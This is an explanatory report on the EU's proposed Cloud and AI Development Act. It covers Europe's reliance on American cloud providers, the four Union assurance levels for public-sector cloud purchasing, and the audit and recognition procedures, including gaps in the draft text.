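# The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act: rules favouring EU-based cloud and AI providers

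## Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers and the background to the proposal

Three American companies hold about 70% of the European cloud market by sales. This is the background to the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA), a proposed EU regulation that the European Commission published on 3 June 2026 and that would apply directly in every member state. CADA would grade cloud services on four "Union assurance levels", according to how far they protect users from foreign control, access and disruption, and require public bodies to buy at a level that suits their work. In some cloud and AI tenders, it would also give bidders points for contributing to a European supply chain.

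### Cloud computing and its link to AI

Cloud computing means renting computing resources over the internet. Instead of buying servers and installing software on them, a customer draws on the provider's machines as the need arises. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for members of the Parliament, sorts cloud services by what the customer gets:

- With an infrastructure service, the customer rents processing, storage or networking, often as a "virtual machine", a simulated computer on which the customer installs an operating system.
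- With a platform service, the provider also supplies the tools for building and running the customer's own applications.
- With an application service, the customer uses finished software, such as an office suite or a videoconference program.

Large AI models depend heavily on cloud services. Training a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, takes high-performance computing, which a company can rent in the cloud. Running the trained model takes less computing power. A small model can run on an ordinary computer, while a large one needs powerful servers or, for more flexibility, the cloud. To train and run models without the cloud, a company would have to buy and maintain its own hardware, at high cost. Dependence on foreign cloud providers therefore tends to lead to dependence in AI.

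### Who supplies the European market

The share of EU enterprises buying cloud services rose from 18% in 2014 to 53% in 2025, when it was above 80% among large firms, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies the proposal. American companies captured most of the growth. In the proposal, the Commission states that EU providers' market share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since, and that three non-EU "hyperscalers" control over 70% of the European market. These very large cloud companies are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

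These numbers match those published a year earlier by the market analysis firm Synergy Research Group in *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), though the two sets differ in coverage. Synergy put the three leaders' share at 70%, rather than above it, for the whole of Europe, including the United Kingdom, one of the two largest markets. It counted infrastructure, platform and hosted private cloud services, which leaves out most application software. Removing the UK could shift the shares slightly in either direction, but the three leaders would still be far ahead of the largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, which had 2% each.

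European providers' share of the local market fell between 2017 and 2024 even though their revenue there more than tripled, because the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Synergy's newer figures are worldwide, so they do not show whether the European split has changed since mid-2025. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) puts the three companies' combined share of global spending at 67% in that quarter, the same as two years earlier. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google's third-quarter share was up three percentage points from a year earlier and Amazon's was down three. This suggests that customers are moving among the hyperscalers more than away from them.

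The Commission attributes the American lead to an early start and to scale. Amazon set up its cloud business in 2002, and commercial services became popular from 2008. The US government was a large early customer. The Central Intelligence Agency gave Amazon a $600 million contract in 2013, and bigger federal contracts followed. Steady public revenue helped the American firms widen their range of services before there was much demand in Europe. Many European providers then stayed within their national markets or became partners and resellers of the hyperscalers. Customers found it expensive to leave a provider once they had built on its proprietary formats, or faced "egress fees" for moving data out. This history probably explains some of CADA's emphasis on public purchasing, though the American contracts came when the market was young. Synergy estimates that US providers now invest about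 €10 billion in Europe every quarter, and its chief analyst, John Dinsdale, considers European companies "unlikely to move the needle much".

CADA also addresses a shortage of data centres. The European Commission expected the EU to have 12.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, measured by electrical power, which was almost 3 gigawatts less than demand, with 65% of the market in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland. Building more data centres would not by itself reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Hyperscalers lease much of the new space. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt counts towards EU capacity, but the company remains under American law.

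### What the American laws allow

Two US laws come up throughout the debate, and the Commission describes both in its impact assessment. The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) lets US law-enforcement authorities demand electronic data in criminal proceedings from any provider under US jurisdiction, whether the data are stored inside or outside the United States. This can include a European company with a sufficient presence in the United States. The authorities need valid legal process, which for the content of communications means a warrant based on probable cause. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence direct US electronic communication service providers to supply information about foreigners outside the United States for intelligence purposes, which the Commission says can include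 bulk collection. Under either law, the US government can obtain data without involving an EU court or authority. Lawyers call such laws extraterritorial because a state uses them to claim power over data or services abroad.

### Earlier attempts to define a sovereign cloud

Providers have sold "sovereign" cloud services for years without an agreed definition of the term. The Commission considers this one cause of Europe's dependence, arguing that European firms cannot profit from an advantage that buyers cannot verify.

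France addresses dependence on foreign cloud providers through SecNumCloud, its security certification for cloud services. The French state requires sensitive data to stay exclusively on certified services, which are run by EU providers or by joint ventures between EU and US companies, so US technology can be used with a European partner. SecNumCloud was still in use when the Commission proposed CADA, but as a French scheme it doesn't determine what authorities in other countries, such as Germany or Poland, should require.

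In 2019 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began work at the Commission's request on the EUCS, an EU-wide certification scheme that cloud companies could use to show that their services were secure enough for the EU market. The scheme became a political battle over sovereignty requirements, according to Euronews (2025). France wanted guarantees equivalent to SecNumCloud's, and one draft would have made non-EU providers form a joint venture with an EU company. ITPro's *EU lawmakers drop sovereignty requirements for cyber security labeling scheme* reports that the drafters dropped that condition in 2024 and required providers only to disclose details such as where they store data.

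The EUCS would have replaced national schemes, so a version without ownership rules would have left France with weaker guarantees than it already had. French opposition prevented adoption in April 2024, and Agence Europe reported a further postponement that June, even though 26 European interest groups had urged governments to adopt the scheme quickly. According to *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025), supporters intended the sovereignty requirements to strengthen security, but the requirements could also make it harder for EU customers to use services from abroad.

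That argument remains unresolved within the EUCS, and the Commission now wants to move it to CADA. In January 2026 it proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act, the scheme's legal basis, so that certification would address only technical risks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). When it proposed CADA in June, the Commission announced that work on the EUCS would resume. The EUCS could then serve as proof of a service's cybersecurity, while CADA would deal with who controls the provider.

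In October 2025, the European Commission published its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), a set of criteria that applied only to its own tenders. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Cloud providers see EU Commission set out its approach to ‘cloud sovereignty’*, noted at once that it might be a preview of the Cloud and AI Development Act. The framework has eight objectives, which range from ownership and legal exposure to the supply chain, security and environmental sustainability. For each objective, the buyer grades a service from SEAL-0 to SEAL-4 (SEAL stands for Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level).

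A service's overall grade is its lowest grade on any objective, so strong legal protection cannot make up for a weak supply chain. The buyer sets a minimum grade, then uses a separate weighted score to compare the offers that meet it. Under the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, EU law applies at SEAL-2, but material foreign dependencies remain. If the owner of the underlying technology cut off access, the service would keep running but without updates or security patches. At SEAL-3, non-EU parties have only marginal control. SEAL-4 requires complete EU control of technology and operations.

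The Commission set SEAL-2 as the minimum for its first tender under the framework and chose four winners in April 2026. The contracts are worth €180 million over six years, according to Reuters' *EU Commission awards 180 million euro cloud contract to four European providers* (2026). The European Commission (2026) announced that offers led by Post Telecom of Luxembourg, STACKIT of Germany and Scaleway of France reached SEAL-3. An offer led by Belgium's Proximus, which uses services from S3NS, a joint venture of the French company Thales and Google Cloud, reached SEAL-2. The Commission took the result as proof that non-European technology can meet the minimum when EU companies operate it under strict conditions.

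No winner reached SEAL-4, and the Commission acknowledged in its guidance that the grade is not relevant today because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. It also found that checking bidders' own declarations took buyers a great deal of effort. The tender shows that European suppliers can win a demanding contract, but it is small. Its value of €30 million a year is about 0.05% of what European customers spent on cloud infrastructure in 2024. The Commission continues to apply the framework to its own digital services and plans an updated version. CADA's Union assurance levels are a separate scale with their own criteria, so a SEAL-3 service would not automatically hold level 3.

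### From the Draghi report to the June 2026 package

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, recommended an EU cloud and AI development act in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness. He considered computing and AI necessary for long-term growth. He also urged the EU to maintain a presence in areas where it needs technological sovereignty, giving "sovereign cloud" solutions for security and encryption as an example. The planned act then appeared in the mission letter of Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. In 2025, a report in the European Parliament called on the Commission to introduce the act and define "sovereign cloud".

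On 5 December 2025, in conclusions on digital competitiveness, the Council, where national ministers meet, called for CADA to include common criteria for sovereign cloud services to address the risks of dependence, including extraterritorial laws. According to the Commission's impact assessment, the Council referred to "highly critical use cases", but the recital describing this request in the proposal omits those words. The difference matters because CADA would set a minimum of Union assurance level 1 for every public body that buys cloud services, including those whose work is not critical.

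The Commission held a public consultation between April and July 2025, which drew 436 responses, and officials discussed the options with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, whose companies the rules would affect. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave a positive opinion on 8 May 2026 and asked for further improvements. Less than four weeks later, the Commission presented CADA as part of a European Technological Sovereignty Package, alongside a revised Chips Act on semiconductors and a strategy for open-source software.

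### The parts of the proposal and the way into law

The rules on foreign control are one part of a much longer text:

| Part of CADA | Articles | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | 1–2 | Set out the subject matter and definitions |
| Title II | 3–9 | Support research and adoption in cloud and AI, and help selected frontier AI projects to get computing resources |
| Title III | 10–15 | Speed up permits for data centres in special zones and track the EU's capacity |
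| Title IV, assurance levels | 16–28 | Create the four Union assurance levels, the procedure for recognising services, and penalties |
| Title IV, public purchasing | 29–33 | Require risk assessments and minimum levels, and add award criteria for "Union added value" |
| Title IV, shared resources | 34–40 | Let public bodies share spare capacity and buy jointly through the Commission |
| Title IV, open source | 41–44 | Encourage public bodies to use and share open-source software |
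| Title V | 45–48 | Give the Commission powers to add detail, and set the review and the dates of application |

CADA rests on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 173(3) lets the EU support the competitiveness of industry but not harmonise national laws, and the Commission uses it for the research initiatives in Title II. Article 114 allows harmonisation where it helps the internal market to function. The Commission uses it for the data-centre and cloud rules, arguing that providers find it hard to work across borders because public buyers' practices differ and sovereignty criteria are inconsistent. The national schemes partly support this argument, and EUISS, the EU's institute for security studies, also finds that having many different national cloud standards has fragmented the market.

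Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the Parliament and the Council must now both approve the same text, according to the European Parliament's official summary of the file, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Each examines the proposal and suggests amendments, and the two then negotiate a final version with the Commission. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the details to change. On 18 November 2026 the Parliament's research service still listed the proposal as legislation in progress. If the two institutions adopt it, member states would have one year from its entry into force to draw up national cloud and AI strategies, and the Commission would review how the regulation works after five years.

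## The four assurance levels and what each requires of a provider

Article 16 of CADA would require a cloud provider to meet one of the four Union assurance levels before it could serve a public body or an EU institution. Annex II of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the criteria. A service would have to meet every criterion for its own level and, under Article 20, for all lower levels, so ownership safeguards could not make up for a missing cybersecurity certificate.

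The criteria cover software but not hardware. Servers and chips generally have to be in the EU, but they can come from any country. CADA therefore avoids the problem that made SEAL-4, the top grade in the Commission's own tenders, unattainable. No level requires EU-made hardware, contrary to Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, which cites the Financial Times and reports that the most critical tier effectively would.

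Article 16 would let the Commission amend the criteria without a new law, by adopting a delegated act. The act would take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objected within two months, or within five if either asked for more time. The Commission would have to review the criteria at least every 18 months.

### Sovereignty without a definition

Szczepanski (2026), in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*, counted the words "sovereign" and "sovereignty" 72 times in the proposal's 129 pages. Article 2 defines terms such as "frontier AI", "data centre" and "control", but neither of these words. The nearest thing to a definition is in the attached financial statement, where the European Commission describes sovereign services as those beyond the reach of foreign policies that could lead to data access or interruptions. That description is part of a statement of objectives and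 has no legal force. It also does not fit level 1, which has no criterion against foreign orders for data.

In place of a definition, Annex II sets criteria, and a service would be sovereign to the degree that it met them. The Commission lists the risks behind these criteria in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles: sabotage and remote manipulation, espionage, and economic or political coercion through sanctions, lock-in or monopoly pricing. The criteria address most of these risks, but none of them limits prices or makes it easier for a customer to leave. A level 4 provider could still lock in its customers, although another EU law, the Data Act, has rules on switching.

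Graded criteria give buyers something to check, but they also make "sovereign" a very broad term. The "sovereignty framework" would cover both an American-owned service at level 1 and a European-owned one at level 4, and the Commission has cautioned against treating "sovereign" as a synonym for "European". A public body that asked for a sovereign cloud without naming a level would be setting a very low requirement.

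### What counts as foreign control

The levels differ mainly in their rules on who controls the provider. CADA takes its definition of control from the law behind the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development. That law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), defines control as "the ability to exercise a decisive influence on a legal entity", either directly or through intermediate companies.

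Because the definition uses the word "ability", an American parent company that never interferes with its Irish subsidiary still controls it. A minority shareholder can also have control if it can block strategic decisions. But a European company can have many American shareholders without being under American control, as long as none of them has decisive influence. Law firms often describe level 3 as requiring EU "ownership", as Jones Day does in *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, but the legal test is control.

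Annex III lists evidence for auditors, which suggests how they would apply the definition of control. They would look at every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, at vetoes and board appointments, and at loans that make the provider dependent on someone else. The 5% figure is a threshold for disclosure, and a shareholder above it does not automatically have control. A supply contract can also confer control if it lasts a very long time and gives the supplier power similar to an owner's, which could affect European companies that run licensed American software.

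The Defence Fund also supplied a model for CADA's safeguards. Its rules exclude foreign-controlled companies unless the country where they are established approves guarantees. These include assurances that the owner will not restrict the company's ability to do the work and that foreign parties cannot access sensitive information. Annex II repeats much of this wording and adds protection against service interruptions and foreign sanctions. CADA would be stricter in one respect, because at level 3 the Commission would first have to approve the owner's home country, whereas a subsidiary of a company from any country can apply to the Defence Fund with guarantees.

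### The levels side by side

| Criterion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal establishment | Provider in the EU | Provider and subcontractors in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Infrastructure and assets | In the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU |
| Customer data | In the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | Sensitive data in the EU without exception |
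| Staff | No rule on location or citizenship | In the EU; EU citizens available if the buyer needs them | In the EU and EU citizens | As level 3 |
| Technical support | Possible from outside the EU, with safeguards | Only from within the EU | Only from within the EU, by EU residents and by firms free of foreign control | As level 3 |
| Foreign-controlled provider | Eligible | Eligible with safeguards against access, disruption and sanctions | Not eligible, unless the Commission has recognised the owner's country | Not eligible |
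| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | Certificate at "substantial" | Certificate at "substantial" | Certificate at "high" |
| Software | No inventory or code audit | Inventory, blocks on remote tampering, source-code audits and a migration plan | As level 2 | As level 3, plus no foreign control over components |
| Who checks | The provider itself | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |

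### Level 1: a European location

At level 1, the provider needs a legal entity in the EU and must keep its infrastructure and customer data there, unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. Customer data includes metadata and telemetry (technical records a service collects about its use), so a company with European data centres could still fall short if it sent telemetry to engineers elsewhere. Support staff can work outside the EU if the provider can trace what they do and keeps its operational autonomy. The provider must also follow state-of-the-art cybersecurity standards and disclose and supervise its subcontractors.

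One criterion at this level requires a foreign-controlled provider to guarantee, with support from independent sources, that no law or practice in its owner's country makes it report software flaws to the authorities before they are known to have been exploited. A government that learns of a flaw before a fix exists could use it to break into systems. A provider whose owner's country required such reporting could not sell to the EU public sector at any level, whatever technical safeguards it used.

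Level 1 does not stop a provider from obeying a foreign order for data. US investigators with a valid CLOUD Act warrant could still obtain files from an American company's level 1 service in Frankfurt. The public body mostly gains knowledge of where its data are and who handles them.

Some summaries make level 1 sound simpler than it is. Jones Day mentions only processing and storage on EU infrastructure and omits the rule on software flaws. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) has a fuller list but presents EU-based infrastructure as an addition at level 2, although it is already a criterion at level 1, where the buyer can waive it. Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech, is closer to the text when it calls level 1 a baseline that is "already substantial".

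### Level 2: foreign owners with limited power

At Level 2, the buyer can no longer waive the location requirement for infrastructure, and the requirement extends to staff. Technical support must be carried out entirely within the EU, so an engineer in Seattle could not log in to repair a fault. Subcontractors must also have an establishment in the EU.

A foreign-controlled provider can still qualify, but it has to demonstrate legal, technical and organisational measures which ensure that:

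- the owner does not use its control to restrict the provider's ability to deliver the service;
- no foreign government or company can gain access to customer data;
- no foreign government or company can interrupt the service or reduce its quality;
- the owner's control does not oblige the provider to apply foreign sanctions, embargoes or similar measures, unless these are legitimate under EU or national law.

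The last condition would matter if, for example, the US sanctioned an official at a European public body. US law might require an American parent company to stop serving that person. At level 2, its European subsidiary would need arrangements that let it keep serving them, unless EU or national law supported the sanctions. "Equivalent legal or administrative measures" probably extends this requirement to export controls on software.

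Annex III sets a demanding standard of proof for the other conditions. The provider has to be "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for customer data, even encrypted data, or with a request to disrupt the service. A promise to challenge a warrant in court would therefore not be enough. The provider should also keep a record of such requests, inform the customer and confirm that it has refused.

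Technical and operational inability seem achievable for some services. A provider can encrypt stored files with keys that only the customer holds, and it can deny the parent company any administrator accounts. This is harder for services that must read the data to process it. Legal inability is more difficult for an American company to achieve, because of the CLOUD Act. An auditor would have to decide whether separating the European business also puts its data beyond the parent's legal reach.

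Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports that the Commission's impact assessment found non-European companies "could also be eligible" for level 2 if they demonstrate the absence of foreign interference. But in the proposal's recitals, the Commission criticises the tailored services that providers have launched in response to worries about sovereignty, arguing that they leave users exposed to extraterritorial laws and possible disruption. If that is right, existing "sovereign" versions of foreign-controlled clouds would need further separation to reach level 2.

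#### Certificates and data used for AI

Level 2 requires a European cybersecurity certificate graded at least "substantial", the middle of three grades, from a scheme such as the unfinished EUCS. Until an EU scheme is available, providers would use national schemes where they exist and otherwise show that they meet the highest standards under EU law. Providers could therefore reach level 2 before the EUCS is ready, although Covington's summary mentions only the EU certificate. For some time, two services at this level could have passed quite different security tests.

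Providers also could not allow data generated by use of the service to be used to train or fine-tune an AI system operated by a foreign state or a company established abroad. Those data could not leave the EU "in any case". However, a separate rule lets a buyer explicitly send customer data abroad, and customer data include data produced through use of the service. The two rules therefore conflict, and the Parliament and the Council would need to settle which one prevails.

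#### What a provider must know about its software

From level 2 upwards, the provider needs a software bill of materials, a formal inventory of the components in its software, and a list of the dependencies that matter for the service. For software from companies outside the EU, it must block remote features that someone could use to tamper with or disrupt the system, including during updates. Security-relevant components from foreign manufacturers must undergo source-code audits.

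A European provider cannot arrange such an audit alone, since the software company has to give the auditor access to its code. If the company refuses, the provider may have to replace the component or give up the assurance level. The provider also needs a migration plan in case the supplier fails or a foreign government restricts the software. Under Annex III, the provider should identify and test an alternative, or at least a fallback with minimal functions.

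The rule on foreign software may have a gap. It applies where a company established outside the EU has "provided, owned, and licensed" the software. If the rule is read literally, software that an American company licensed through an Irish subsidiary might not meet all three conditions. The rule on source-code audits would be harder to avoid this way because it refers to foreign "manufacturers".

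Level 2 would also require European companies to separate any foreign subsidiary from the parent, so that the subsidiary cannot access customer data or instruct EU staff to hand it over. A European provider with a sufficient American presence would still be subject to US jurisdiction, but the separation would make a US order harder to carry out.

### Level 3: EU control

The biggest change in requirements is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, a provider can have a foreign controlling owner if it limits what that owner can do. At level 3, neither the provider nor its relevant subcontractors can be under foreign control, even with such limits in place.

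The exception is for providers whose owners come from a country that the Commission has recognised. They would still need the level 2 safeguards and should allow reasonable access to their code. Companies could not obtain the exception through their own engineering, since it depends first on the laws and market access of their home country. Annex II mistakenly cites Article 19, which covers self-assessment, for this exception. The recognition of countries is in Article 18.

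Level 3 also requires all staff involved in a service to be EU citizens, with security clearance if they handle classified information. At level 2, a provider only has to make such staff available if the buyer decides it needs them. Annex III suggests that "personnel" could include customer support and everyone with management control of the company. An EU-owned provider might have to move a Ukrainian engineer living in Berlin to other work, or reconsider an American chief executive's role. Covington's description of level 3 leaves out the citizenship requirement, which could be one of the harder criteria for a European firm with an international workforce to meet.

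The subcontractor rules at levels 1 and 2 cover every outside firm that has a direct contract with the provider and contributes to the service. Levels 3 and 4 narrow this to firms that may also need access to classified or sensitive information. An American-owned company that only rented out data-centre space and power might therefore fall outside the ban on foreign control, but it would still have to meet the level 2 safeguards because the levels are cumulative.

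The software criteria are almost the same as at level 2, so a level 3 service can run on American software. Annex III includes a note, directly after its guidance on foreign software at level 3, that joint ventures between EU and foreign companies "can qualify for this level". The venture would still have to pass the control test. If the foreign partner could veto strategic decisions, an auditor might well conclude that it had decisive influence.

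### Level 4: control over the software

At level 4, the ban on foreign control has no exception, and the provider needs a cybersecurity certificate at the "high" level. Data that a risk assessment identifies as sensitive must stay in the EU, even if the buyer would prefer otherwise.

The larger change is that the provider must demonstrate that no foreign state or company has effective control over the design, development, maintenance and evolution of its software components. Effective control includes the ability to influence technical direction, maintenance priorities, security fixes and long-term continuity. A source-code audit alone cannot satisfy this criterion. Even if an auditor finds no hidden access in an American database, the American company still decides when to repair it and whether to discontinue it.

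Covington summarises this as a duty on the provider to retain effective control over all software components. The criterion seems slightly more permissive. It requires the provider to prove the absence of foreign control, which the provider could presumably do while using software developed by another European company.

Annex II has no threshold for minor components, so on a strict reading, one small library under a foreign company's control could keep a service at level 3. The scope of the hardware exclusion is also unclear. Annex III lists firmware (the software built into hardware) and BIOS updates among the changes that auditors should examine. A provider could therefore use an American processor, but the code the processor needs to run might not be acceptable. If auditors applied the criterion to all firmware and drivers, level 4 could become almost as hard to reach as SEAL-4.

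### Four hypothetical providers

Suppose an American company runs an ordinary cloud region from data centres in Germany and Ireland. An Irish subsidiary signs the contracts, and engineers in the United States provide some of the support. This service could reach level 1 if the company kept telemetry as well as customer files in the EU. For level 2, it would also need EU-based staff and support, the certificate and the software audits, and it would have to satisfy the "unable to comply" test. It could not reach a higher level while the American parent remained in control and the United States lacked recognition.

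Jones Day suggests that companies with localised governance, EU-only teams and cryptographic separation might reach level 2 "or potentially level 3". Those measures could help at level 2, but none of them necessarily changes who has decisive influence over the company. William Fry's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* more accurately concludes that the American hyperscalers could not meet the top two levels without significant corporate restructuring. That restructuring would have to transfer control, which setting up another wholly owned European subsidiary would not do.

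A second provider belongs entirely to European companies but runs an American hyperscaler's software under licence in its own data centres. It could reach level 3 if the American company allowed the source-code audits and the licence did not amount to control over the provider. A very long contract combined with shares or board rights could indicate such control. The provider would also need a tested plan for replacing the software, which could be difficult when one supplier provides almost everything. It could not reach level 4, because the American company would still decide how the software develops. If the US government blocked updates, the service might keep running for a while, but the provider would have to migrate.

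A third provider, also under EU control, has built most of its platform itself but uses an American database and a few American security tools. It too could reach level 3, with fewer audits and a more manageable migration plan. To reach level 4, it would have to replace every component that a foreign company controls. Until then, it would have the same level as the second provider despite depending much less on American technology.

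The fourth provider is under EU control and runs open-source software, whose licence lets anyone inspect, change and reuse the code. No foreign company could withdraw the code the provider already uses, and its engineers can maintain their own version if the original project changes direction or stops. This provider has the best chance of reaching level 4, assuming it meets the criteria on staff, data and security.

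Open source would not guarantee the result, though. American companies contribute heavily to many open-source projects, and an American foundation hosts Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many servers. Auditors might find foreign control over development if they looked at who influences the public project, but none if they looked at the version that the provider maintains. Looking at the provider's version seems more sensible, since the other approach could exclude much of the software that European clouds rely on. But Annex II does not specify which approach to use, and under Annex III providers should notify customers if open-source software comes under the control of a foreign company or foundation. A provider that only installed each update would have a weaker case than one with engineers who could maintain the code on their own.

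### Whether an American provider could qualify

The headline section of Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) describes CADA as setting "standards no US provider can legally meet". This is correct for level 4, and for level 3 if an American owner controls the provider and the Commission has not recognised the United States. Henna Virkkunen, who presented the proposal, called level 3 "very difficult" for US companies at present because of the CLOUD Act.

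The claim is wrong as a description of the whole framework. Tech Times later acknowledges that major US providers already meet the location requirement at level 1. According to Agence Europe, the Commission's impact assessment likewise finds that the hyperscalers generally have offers that would meet level 1. The Commission estimates that this level would be enough for 70% of public-sector use cases, with 20% at level 2, 9% at level 3 and 1% at level 4. It based these estimates on discussions with only three public authorities, and the percentages count use cases rather than spending, so they are a rough guide to the business at stake.

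The uncertain part is the 20% at level 2. Virkkunen's explanation for level 3 complicates it, because the criterion on preventing foreign access has the same wording at both levels. If the CLOUD Act alone prevents an American company from meeting that criterion, level 2 is closed to it as well. If encryption and a separate European operation are enough to meet it, level 2 is open, and the remaining obstacles at level 3 are American control and the lack of recognition for the United States. The proposal does not settle which reading is correct. American companies could still earn licence fees at level 3 by supplying software to an EU-controlled operator, even where they could not provide the cloud service themselves.

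## How a provider is checked and how a non-EU country can qualify

Providers would assess their own services at level 1, but at levels 2 to 4 they would need an audit by an outside firm. A national authority would then normally decide whether to recognise the service, and its decision would be valid in every member state. Under Articles 17 and 20, private firms would carry out the audits and the authorities would review the results, although Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports Henna Virkkunen as saying that national authorities would be responsible for the audits.

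### Self-assessment at level 1

To reach level 1, a provider would check its service against the criteria, keep documents that support its conclusion and publish an "EU statement of conformity". Issuing the statement would make the provider responsible for the service's compliance. A large provider would also have to send the statement and its evidence to the authority and wait for recognition.

Small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets, would skip that last step because every member state would recognise their statements automatically. This would spare small European providers months of waiting, but no authority would have to check their evidence before a public body signed a contract. It is also unclear who would enter these services in the public register, since the text gives that job to the authority that recognised the service.

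The trade publication ComplexDiscovery points out that auditors would examine who owns and controls a provider only from level 2 upwards. Yet one level 1 criterion, on foreign laws about reporting software flaws, applies only to foreign-controlled providers. A small provider would therefore decide for itself whether that criterion applied. The Commission expects level 1 to be enough for most public-sector uses, although it has no yearly review.

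### The audit at levels 2 to 4

Suppose a French company wants to sell document storage to a Polish ministry at level 3. It would first choose an auditing firm and pay for the audit. Annex III of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) lists the evidence the auditor should request. Leases, utility bills and payroll records would show whether the company operates in the EU. The company would give the street address of every site it uses, including those for backups and logs, and provide records showing who can access customer data. Its subcontractors would have to disclose their ownership too. The auditor could also ask for evidence that is not on the list.

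After looking at shareholdings, company rules, contracts and loans, the auditor should ask whether anyone controls the provider by other means. Annex III accepts a declaration from the provider's own management board that no such control exists, so the auditor might have to rely on the provider's word.

The auditor would give a positive opinion only if all the evidence showed compliance. A negative opinion would come with recommended changes and a timetable for making them.

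Because the provider chooses and pays the auditor, a firm could win business by being lenient. Article 20 has three rules against this:

- The fee cannot depend on the result.
- The firm cannot have sold the provider other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- The firm cannot have audited the provider under CADA in the previous ten years.

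The ten-year rule is very strict if read literally. Each audit covers one service, but the rule applies to the whole provider, so a company that launched a second service a year later would need a second auditing firm. Yet Article 20 also lets the original firm review its own audit each year. The Parliament and the Council would need to clarify whether those reviews count as audits.

A provider that received a negative opinion could hire another firm, and no article requires it to disclose the first opinion. Auditors must have "proven expertise", but the proposal does not name a body to accredit them. The Commission could later add rules on their competence. Article 24 requires member states to set penalties for providers but does not mention auditors.

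The main safeguard is that the auditor would not make the final decision. The provider would have to give the authority the audit report and all the evidence the auditor saw, and the authority would share both with its counterparts in other member states. The authorities would catch a lenient audit only if they had enough skilled staff to examine the evidence in time.

### Recognition by one country and review by the others

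Only the member state where a provider has its main establishment could enforce these rules. The main establishment is the head office or registered office from which the provider runs its main financial functions and its operations. In the example, the French authority would assess the evidence. If satisfied, it would send a draft decision to the other member states' authorities, which could object or ask for clarification. If the Polish authority objected and the French authority kept its draft, Poland could refer the case to the Commission for a binding ruling.

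| Step | Deadline in the text |
|---|---|
| Authority assesses the evidence | 60 days after accepting the application |
| Pause while the provider supplies missing information | 30 days in total, or longer if justified |
| Provider comments on a planned rejection | 30 days |
| Other member states review the draft decision | 60 days |
| Authority responds to an objection | 15 days |
| Commission rules on a dispute | None |

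An application without complications would therefore take two to four months from the day the authority accepted it. Member states would have until CADA begins to apply, a year after its entry into force, to designate their authorities. If they took the full year, public bodies would have to start buying recognised services before the authorities could have recognised any, apart from small providers' services at level 1.

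### Duties after recognition

The authority would enter the service in a public register run by the Commission. If an auditor later withdrew its opinion or the authority revoked the recognition, the register would show this for five years. It would not show rejected applications or how much public bodies use each level. In its *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act CADA* (2026), Eurosmart, an association of digital security companies, calls for more reporting on how the levels work in practice.

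Recognition would not expire, but a provider at levels 2 to 4 would have to submit its audit for review every year, to the same firm or a different one. Providers at every level would have to report "as soon as possible" any change that might affect their recognition. If an American investor bought a controlling stake in the French company, for instance, the auditor and then the authority would reassess the service.

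The authority could inspect a provider's premises, question its staff, order the provider to end an infringement and impose fines. CADA sets no minimum or maximum fine. Each member state would set its own rules on fines, taking into account factors such as the provider's EU turnover, so the same infringement could lead to a much larger fine in one country than in another.

Customers could claim compensation for damage caused by a provider's infringement. This would be most useful after a service interruption, when a public body could add up its costs. If a foreign government had secretly obtained data, the customer might never find out, and even if it did, it would struggle to put a price on the harm.

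### What another country could do about a doubtful recognition

After recognition, other member states would have much less power. If the Polish authority suspected that the French service had fallen below level 3, it could ask the French authority to investigate under Article 28. The French authority would have to take the request into account and reply within two months, explaining its assessment and any action it had taken or planned. This period would pause while it waited for additional information.

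If the French authority replied that nothing was wrong, Poland could do nothing more under Article 28. The Commission could make the same kind of request, but it could issue a binding ruling only before the service was recognised. It could also take France to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply EU law, but that usually takes years. Meanwhile, the service would keep its recognition throughout the EU, including in Poland.

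Article 28 also covers only a provider that "no longer fulfils" the criteria, which might exclude a service that never met them. A country that missed a flaw during the 60-day review could therefore have difficulty raising it later. Even the home authority has no general power to revoke a recognition. The text mentions revocation only where a provider supplied incorrect or misleading information, or where someone reported a change.

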